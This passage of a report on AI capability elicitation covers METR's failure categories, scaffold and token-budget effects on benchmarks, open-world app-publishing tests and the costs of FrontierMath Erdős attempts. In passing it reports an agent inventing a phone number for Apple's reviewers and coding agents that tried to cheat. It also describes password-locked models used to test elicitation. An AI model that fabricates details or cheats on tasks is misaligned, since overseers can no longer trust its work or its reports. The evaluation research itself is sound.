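| Spurious | A small fix would work on almost any task | Refusing the task; a bug that cuts off the instructions; submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of token budget left | Fix it and run the task again, patch over it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off | A fix for one task might cause trouble on others | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out; a browsing tool that misreads one website | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and let any remaining cases count |
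| Real | There is no obvious fix | Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea; failing to use information from earlier in the task | Let it count as a failure |

A bad habit is spurious if it consistently errs in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. For example, if a model always underestimates how difficult tasks are, training could correct the habit. If it overestimates difficulty just as often, the problem is more likely to be poor judgement.

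*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a failure that fits the spurious category. Agents repairing software often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty, so they scored nothing even if the repair was good. Adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by more than two percentage points.

Finally, the evaluator scores the agent on a test set not used for tuning, because the tuning may have taught the agent to handle only the tasks in the development set. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a sign of this.

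How the evaluator sorts the failures can make a large difference to the score. Suppose an agent solves 22 of 40 test tasks, a raw score of 55%, and that 8 of its 18 failures are spurious, 4 are trade-offs and 6 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 75%, and counting the trade-offs as well raises it to 85%.

But counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate the agent's score, because the agent might have failed that task for another reason. On the 32 tasks without a spurious failure, it succeeded 69% of the time. If the other eight tasks are no harder, rerunning them after the fix would add five or six successes and bring the total score to about 69%. A rerun therefore seems better when it is practical, though counting spurious failures as successes is safer for a developer who is mainly worried about missing a dangerous ability.

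METR suggests several ways to check an evaluator's work. A third party can read the records of the test runs and confirm that each remaining failure has an acceptable explanation. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may be caused by a crash or an ambiguous instruction. Evaluators can also test their elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure is good enough, the model should score as well without the password as with it.

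The rules make it easier to raise a score than to lower one. An evaluator may rerun a suspicious success only if the task or agent has a clear bug, or if people who attempt the task again find it easier than before. To exclude a task because the model has memorised the answer, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, and not just a surprisingly good score. This bias towards higher scores makes sense for a safety test, where a developer has an interest in explaining successes away. It would be a problem if a company used the same test to advertise its agent, because the company would benefit from a higher score.

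When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are distinct or behave as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR's later work on time horizons kept only part of this method. Kapoor and colleagues list that work among the benchmarks whose evaluators read agents' records for errors and cheating. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of their models and did less for the others. They treated the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. The 2024 guidelines aimed for a score that already allowed for some further elicitation, whereas a lower bound leaves readers to make that allowance themselves. Uneven tuning may also explain part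 of the difference between two models' horizons.

### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold can be very simple. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for programming. Each has a loop that asks the model for an action, carries it out and returns the result. The rest of the code handles the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, any coordination between agents, and ways for users to add features. The smallest agent, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and a command line as its only tool.

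Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that use real reports of software problems. The agent must change the program's code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems checked by people, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 more complex ones in several programming languages. Mini-SWE-agent's developers report that it scores in the same range on Verified as systems a thousand times its size, though Barbaste and colleagues caution that these figures come from different models and dates.

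Two papers show how scores change when the model stays the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles published scores on Verified, and *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) introduces a scaffold and tests it on Pro against an older one, SWE-agent.

| Model | Benchmark | Simpler scaffold | More elaborate scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
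| Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pro | 42.7% | 45.5% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 43.6% | 52.7% | 9.1 |

Neither the figures for Verified nor those for the two Claude models on Pro can settle whether newer models need less help. The Verified figures might suggest that they do, but the Claude models show the reverse. The Verified scores come from different sources whose settings do not always match, and the developers of a new scaffold have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its rival.

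Still, the differences are large enough to reverse the order of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.7% with the Confucius scaffold, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% with Anthropic's own scaffold. The gap is only about five problems, so it is fairer to call this a tie. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) reports a bigger gain from another scaffold, which raised Sonnet 4.5 from 43.7% to 62.2%. That is higher than the 59.1% that GPT-5.4, the best model on the benchmark's public ranking, scored with the small mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

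#### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Starace tried to isolate the effect of the scaffold by running the same models on the same questions in three scaffolds. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and gave each pairing of model and scaffold three attempts at every question. Starace registered the predictions in advance. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

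The simplest scaffold used ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model took turns as a planner, an actor that carried out the steps, and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Excluding runs affected by a software fault, the differences between each model's best and worst scaffold were as follows:

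| Model | Difference at level 1, in points | Difference at level 2, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The scaffold made the largest difference to Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easy questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of these models, was the most sensitive.

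The 28-point difference should be treated with some caution because it excludes runs affected by a software fault. The fault occurred only with the Claude models, mostly in their runs with the two planning scaffolds. If the affected runs are counted as failures, the difference for Opus at level 2 falls to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability. But it occurred while the agents were fetching web pages, so the excluded runs may have involved unusually awkward questions.

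The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the others, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. In the statistical analysis, the two planning scaffolds, which shared the same tools, multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools may explain much of Opus's gain. They can't explain everything, because Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easy questions when it had to plan first, clearly fewer than with the other planning scaffold and the same tools.

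None of these scores is a maximum for its model. To control costs, Starace ran the models without the mode in which they reason at length before answering, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may partly compensate for this. The study gives good evidence that a score from a single scaffold can be far too low, but weaker evidence about how large the gap between scaffolds would be with that mode on.

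The weaker scaffold, ReAct, did not save money either. At level 2, it used an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 when the model planned first, and it recovered from errors less often. Gemini with the plan-first scaffold was both the most accurate combination at that level, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

#### Different scaffolds, different problems

Two scaffolds with similar scores may succeed on different tasks. Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source scaffolds on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, all running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best scaffold solved 147 problems. Together, the five solved 184, but only 52 of these were solved by every scaffold.

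An evaluator using only the best of the five scaffolds would have missed 37 problems that the same model could solve with the others, or 20% of the combined total. Using any other single scaffold would have missed between 65 and 82. Part of this gap is probably luck, since five scaffolds get five chances at each problem, and repeated runs of one scaffold would also have solved some new problems. The comparison didn't include repeated runs, so it can't separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of different scaffolds.

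Hao and colleagues argue that people have explored only a small part of what scaffolds could do, and they built a system to automate that exploration. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the records of a weaker model, GPT-5 mini, attempting about 20 practice tasks, and then rewrites the weaker model's scaffold. With the rewritten scaffolds, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2% over thirteen sets of test tasks, against 60.6% for the best competing method. When GPT-5 mini did the rewriting itself, the new scaffolds did not beat human designs in most of the fields tested.

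METR's procedure depends on the idea of a "moderate" amount of further work, which is harder to define when AI models can do some of that work. A fix that would have taken an engineer weeks in 2024 may now take a strong model an afternoon. To estimate what people could get out of a model next year, an evaluator has to guess how good the tools for improving it will be by then.

#### Two scores for one model

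For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles in a standard scaffold, and 95% on the same day in a scaffold that uses the model developer's own features for managing context.

The 60% score is better for comparing the model with others, because the standard scaffold does not depend on any one company's features. The 95% score is the better measure of the best the model can do on these puzzles, but comparing it with another model's score in the standard scaffold would compare the scaffolds as well as the models.

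The case also shows how a failure can change type. In 2024 METR gave the difficulty of fitting all the necessary information into the context window as an example of a real failure. METR calls a failure real if nobody yet has an easy fix for it, so the cause may be a scaffold that would take a lot of work to improve. If better context management accounts for most of the extra 35 points, the developer has done that work, and the lower score reflected the scaffold more than the model.

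### Published claims and the best available models

Testing an old or cheap model reveals little about the best AI systems, even with perfect elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how often this happens in research on medicine, law, programming, education and science. The study searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, used a language model to extract the details, and compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing.

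For this they needed a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The research group Epoch AI estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Epoch AI sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9, is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.0. Gringras and Salahshoor treat about 12 points as the usual step between major generations of a model.

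In the September 2026 revision of their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available, or slightly less than a generation. The gap has been growing by about four points a year. The 10.45 figure is based on 12,668 papers, of which they could read 4,766 in full. Starace cites an earlier figure of 10.85 points and describes the audit as covering 4,766 papers.

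The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This smaller figure may not apply to the other papers, because researchers who record their dates may also be more careful to use recent models. It seems well established that there is a gap, but not that the typical lag is nearly a full generation.

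The index measures the choice of model, not how well the researchers used it. A paper that tested the best model with a poor prompt and no tools could still have a gap of zero. Information about elicitation is often missing. Among papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full and that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. The claim that "AI fails at diagnosis" may therefore rest on one inexpensive model answering without tools or extended reasoning. The claim might also be true of the best models, but nobody repeated the studies with them to find out.

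### Open-world evaluations

Researchers running a benchmark cannot step in every time an agent encounters a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, in one of several hundred runs. If an agent gets stuck on one while booking a flight, the benchmark records that it failed to book the flight. Kapoor and colleagues consider this one of several ways benchmarks underestimate what agents can do. Benchmarks can also overestimate agents' abilities, because developers can train agents on any task defined precisely enough to be scored automatically.

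One proposed complementary method is the open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one or a few tasks that might take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting, and judge the result mainly by reading the record of what the agent did. They may also help it past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, refusals and crashed software, for much the same reason that METR's procedure overlooks spurious failures. An agent's inability to pass a CAPTCHA shows little about whether it can plan a project or write software, and a person who wanted the agent's help could easily solve the CAPTCHA for it.

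The method suits tasks that are too expensive to run hundreds of times. One example Kapoor and colleagues discuss is an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and could compile Linux, a widely used operating system, but critics pointed out that it failed on much simpler programs. Kapoor and colleagues think the disagreement arose partly because it was not clearly stated what the experiment was measuring. The result is impressive if the experiment was testing whether agents can work productively for a long time, and less so if it was testing whether they can make software that people would want to use.

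#### Publishing an app

For their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already tested programming, so the researchers were more interested in the other steps. A developer has to set up security certificates, write and post a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's forms and respond to any objections from its reviewers.

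The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold. It had broad control of a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service. Setting this up took about eight hours and $50. The team did two practice runs without contacting Apple and fixed several problems in the scaffold. During the real run, they checked on the agent once a day, and it could ask them for help.

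The agent needed 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve the app. It works well apart from a sound switch that does nothing, and one screenshot in the store listing has obvious formatting errors.

Kapoor and colleagues count two errors by the agent. It could not find the login details for the Apple account, which they had given it earlier. It also made up a telephone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the invented number only when they later reviewed the records.

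People intervened five times. A person had to approve certain security prompts, because Apple deliberately prevents software from doing so, and log in to the developer account. Someone also had to restart the scaffold after it crashed once. The team prompted the agent to get their approval before publishing, as Apple's rules required. They counted only the fifth intervention, over the missing login details, as unnecessary.

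I think this way of counting is fair for a test of maximum performance, but somewhat generous as a measure of independence. Someone who wanted the agent to publish apps unsupervised would still have to deal with the security prompts and the crash.

The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost about $25. Nearly all the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, the agent changed how it checked without being told to, and its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour, though checking less often would have saved more.

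The $25 cost makes the result worrying for Apple. At that price, a spammer could submit a thousand apps for $25,000, plus the cost of monitoring them, and would have to set up the scaffold only once. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple before publishing because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in the thousands. The experiment does not show how Apple would respond to so many submissions. It also does not show how well the agent would deal with a rejection, since the reviewers raised no objections.

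### What a few runs can support

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method gives up much of what makes benchmarks useful. Other researchers cannot easily reproduce a result that depends on Apple's reviewers or on the state of the internet that week. An agent might also have found the answer online, in which case its success is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new problem. The record of a long run may be hundreds of millions of tokens long, too much for anyone to read in full, so errors such as the invented number can easily go unnoticed.

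With so few runs, the method is also poor at comparing agents, because chance could affect the results more than any difference between the agents. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The app experiment is therefore good evidence that the agent can publish an app, but almost no evidence of how reliably it can do so. This hardly matters for an early warning about spam, because a spammer can tolerate many rejections.

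Human help also makes it harder to decide how much credit the agent deserves. In another experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and tried to cheat when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Such guidance may include ideas about how to solve the problem, which is very different from approving a security prompt. Kapoor and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what help to allow and recording every intervention, so that readers can at least judge for themselves.

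Success can be hard to define as well. Apple either publishes an app or doesn't, but software can pass its tests and still be poor. Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. Research is even harder to judge. If agents were given the questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, the papers' authors might still reject both results.

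Because the papers are unpublished, the agents could not look up the findings. The original authors would also know the questions well enough to judge the answers, though they might prefer their own approach. An automatic test that checked only whether the code ran could give the agents a high score. But the two rejections would be weak evidence of what the agents cannot do, because two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, and a better scaffold might change either result.

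## How far does the measured maximum rise with the computing allowed?

An agent can also fail because it ran out of tokens. With a larger token budget it can try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes, so a score from a small budget may be well below the best score the same model could reach in the same scaffold. The gap depends heavily on the task. A much larger budget adds more than ten points to the average score on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others.

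### A study with very large budgets

The most systematic evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The data cover twelve models from April 2025 to April 2026, though no benchmark has results for more than ten.

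| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repair software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | Respond to difficult medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
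| Cyber CTFs | Break into small systems and retrieve a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

The main experiment tested six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All of them worked in the same ReAct scaffold. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier parts with a summary, so that the model could continue beyond its context window.

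The agent could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, whereas most published tests allow one. In one condition, it received only a neutral message that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the attempt ended once it had a fully correct answer. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition, except that the cybersecurity tests used only the second condition. To save tokens, a separate model ended an attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row.

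### Reading a success curve

McFadyen and colleagues plot each model's score against the number of tokens used. If attempt i eventually earns a best score of sᵢ, and first reaches that score after κᵢ tokens, the height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all attempts with κᵢ ≤ t,

where N is the number of attempts. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, this is the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer by the time they had used t tokens. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate of the score at every smaller budget. The curve can never fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

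If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more. To measure how fast it is rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

For example, suppose a score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million. Dividing 1.5 by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives a growth rate of about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the trend continued, even this small gain per doubling would bring the score to about 66.5% at 100 million tokens.

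A curve counts here as having levelled off if its growth rate, g, is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the budget. That threshold is strict for the amount of data. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 attempts in each condition, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put g above 1. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, a single success in the second half gives a g of 5.5. It is therefore often uncertain whether one model's curve has levelled off, though a pattern across many models is stronger evidence.

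### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The next table compares scores at the budget typical of published evaluations with scores at the study's own limit. The gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, where they are points on the benchmark's own scale. The ± figures show the spread between models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Average gain | With feedback | Without feedback |
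|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For the first two benchmarks, the spread is nearly as large as the average, so some models gained far more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

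The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend partly on the starting point. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, so McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens. They measured the gain from the top of the range that evaluators usually allow, so the TerminalBench figure covers an increase of only about a third, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Evaluators who allow the most tokens already capture most of this gain, but those who allow the fewest would miss it. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

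HealthBench is the only benchmark where every model levelled off within the usual budget, but the models hardly used the larger budget. Without feedback, every attempt on HealthBench ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and so did more than 90% of attempts on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. A flat curve can therefore mean that the agent stopped producing new answers in this scaffold, rather than that it used millions more tokens without improving. McFadyen and colleagues attribute weak growth to their setup and do not claim that these tasks have a fixed ceiling.

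Performance rises most persistently with computing on the cybersecurity tests. All ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks at 50 million tokens, and AISI found that agents solved about 8% of these tasks only after using at least 10 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier post by AISI and Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in this field. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack and Claude Mythos Preview had completed most of it, which probably explains why both levelled off.

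### Longer tasks and time horizons

A tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tasks determine a time horizon. AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. The longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens that run used. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

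The exact relationship is less clear. AISI describes it as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, and adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are inconsistent, because even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would use only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while going from thousands to millions requires a factor of at least 100. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it wrote the post, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

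Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimated time horizon for the best models on its cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI calculates these horizons at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%.

Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, where the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper. If horizons seemed to double every eight months at 2.5 million tokens, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling every five months. A forecaster who relied on the small budget would underestimate both how capable agents are and how quickly they are improving.

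### What newer models do with a larger budget

A newer model could score higher by solving tasks that earlier models could not, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by needing fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. They counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts solved it, so that a single lucky success would not count. They defined reliability as the share of attempts that solved such a task, and efficiency as the number of output tokens a successful attempt needed.

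They then estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date, allowing for task difficulty. The table converts their estimates into the difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
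| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the CTF tasks, both improved mostly on the harder problems. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but the comparison is slightly unfair to newer models, since they also solve harder tasks that may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve, and the efficiency results were broadly the same. FrontierMath had too few such tasks for this check.

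These are averages, and AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Still, the pattern explains why a small budget can hide progress. If a new model's main advantage is its ability to finish long and difficult tasks, an evaluator who stops every attempt early will see little of it.

### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also spend a larger budget on several separate attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

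1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5%, one attempt will probably fail, but 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer. A person who receives 50 answers and picks one at random is right only 5% of the time. A checker that makes occasional mistakes helps less than it might seem, because the same formula applies to its mistakes. If it wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, it has about a 39% chance of accepting at least one of 50 incorrect answers. The rarer a real success is, the more accurate the checker has to be.

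The formula also assumes that every task has the same p. In practice, p varies, and extra attempts add little on tasks that a model almost always or almost never solves. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. If every question had a 41.7% chance of being solved on each of ten independent attempts, at least one attempt would succeed more than 99% of the time. The score fell short of that partly because each shorter attempt had a tenth of the tokens, and partly because the questions differ in difficulty.

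Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the agent only had to answer questions. It added 28 points on HealthBench, but only about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where an agent often needs a long run to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

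### Does counting the best answer inflate the score?

The success curves give full credit for a correct answer, whether it comes on the first submission or the thirteenth. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain from resubmitting, so some of that gain may come from guessing rather than ability.

Feedback makes the concern more serious, because an agent that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from this benchmark for that reason. Resubmitting still added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback is realistic for a break-in or for software that an agent can test. It is much less realistic for an expert question, because anyone who could reliably mark the answer would have little need to ask.

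To check their results, McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro because models kept their correct answers, but this can only be true of the last submission, since resubmitting without feedback added 12.7 points on that benchmark. The effect of larger budgets and the comparison between one long attempt and several short ones came out the same under both of these rules as under the original one. The check therefore supports the general pattern, but the original scores are still too high for a user who cannot tell which answer is best. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

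Grading errors may also account for some of the 28-point gain from splitting the budget on HealthBench. A language model graded the responses, and its scores differed from those of two stronger graders with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where the analysis of repeated attempts counted 0.38 as a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors go equally in both directions and so cancel out. They do cancel in an average, but when only the best of ten scores counts, that score will tend to be one that the grader set too high. If the errors were independent, the largest of ten would average about 0.37. They were partly shared between responses to the same question, which reduces the effect.

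Other limits of the study could make the maximum look too low. McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, although Starace found that a different scaffold can change a score by more than 20 points. They tried none of the more elaborate ways of using tokens, such as exploring several branches and dropping the weak ones, and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. The FrontierMath result is the least reliable because it comes from only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some during training.

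### Five Erdős problems for $220,000

Recognising a correct answer is hardly a problem in mathematics when a computer can check every step of a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that allows such checking. Guessing is therefore useless, and failed attempts do no harm beyond the money spent on them.

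Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, often with more money and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures.

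| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that five out of 68 is not a benchmark score, because the budgets varied and some problems got more attempts than others. This result is better evidence of Astra's maximum than the official score, but it is less useful for comparing Astra with the other four models because they did not get the extra attempts.

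The cheapest successful attempts on the five problems, one for each, cost $1,586 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including all 172 on 56 other problems. Astra may still be able to solve those 56, since each got only two to five attempts. An agent with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

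Reports that leave out failures can make a capability seem far cheaper than it is. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, writes that the company had asked Astra to try "a bunch of open math problems". Adamczewski and Bloom object that such announcements leave out the failures and often the cost. Without those figures, nobody can work out the average cost of a solution. On Epoch AI's official run, the average was about $10,000.

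The way an evaluator defines the budget can change a model's score, as it did with Problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Astra disproved it during the official run, but the result did not count because the solution cost $405, which was over the limit. Epoch AI had measured the spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. If OpenAI had charged the same for both models, the same run would have given Astra three solved problems instead of two.

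Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this correction is imperfect. Astra could see how much money it had left, but the display still showed about $140 remaining when it had actually spent $300. It might have worked differently had it known the true figure. Estimating a small-budget score from a long run always involves this uncertainty, because an agent that knows it has little of its budget left may stop exploring and write up what it has.

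### Whose budget?

There is no natural limit to how much computing an agent can be given, so a reported maximum needs to state the limit used. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 sources reporting scores on the benchmarks in AISI's study, 42 did not state a token limit and 28 did not state how many submissions the agent could make. They recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against computing. The AI researcher Noam Brown makes a similar argument in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and wants companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of computing.

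The low end of the curve indicates what an amateur could get from the model, and the high end what a company or government could. For a risk assessment, the sensible budget is what the people in the threat model could afford, which may be more than a standard test allows. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 each for earlier runs of The Last Ones, which used up to 100 million tokens per run. Fifty such runs would cost about $4,000, which a criminal group expecting a large ransom could easily afford. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million tokens to save money would measure what the model could do for an attacker with less money than the one people are worried about.

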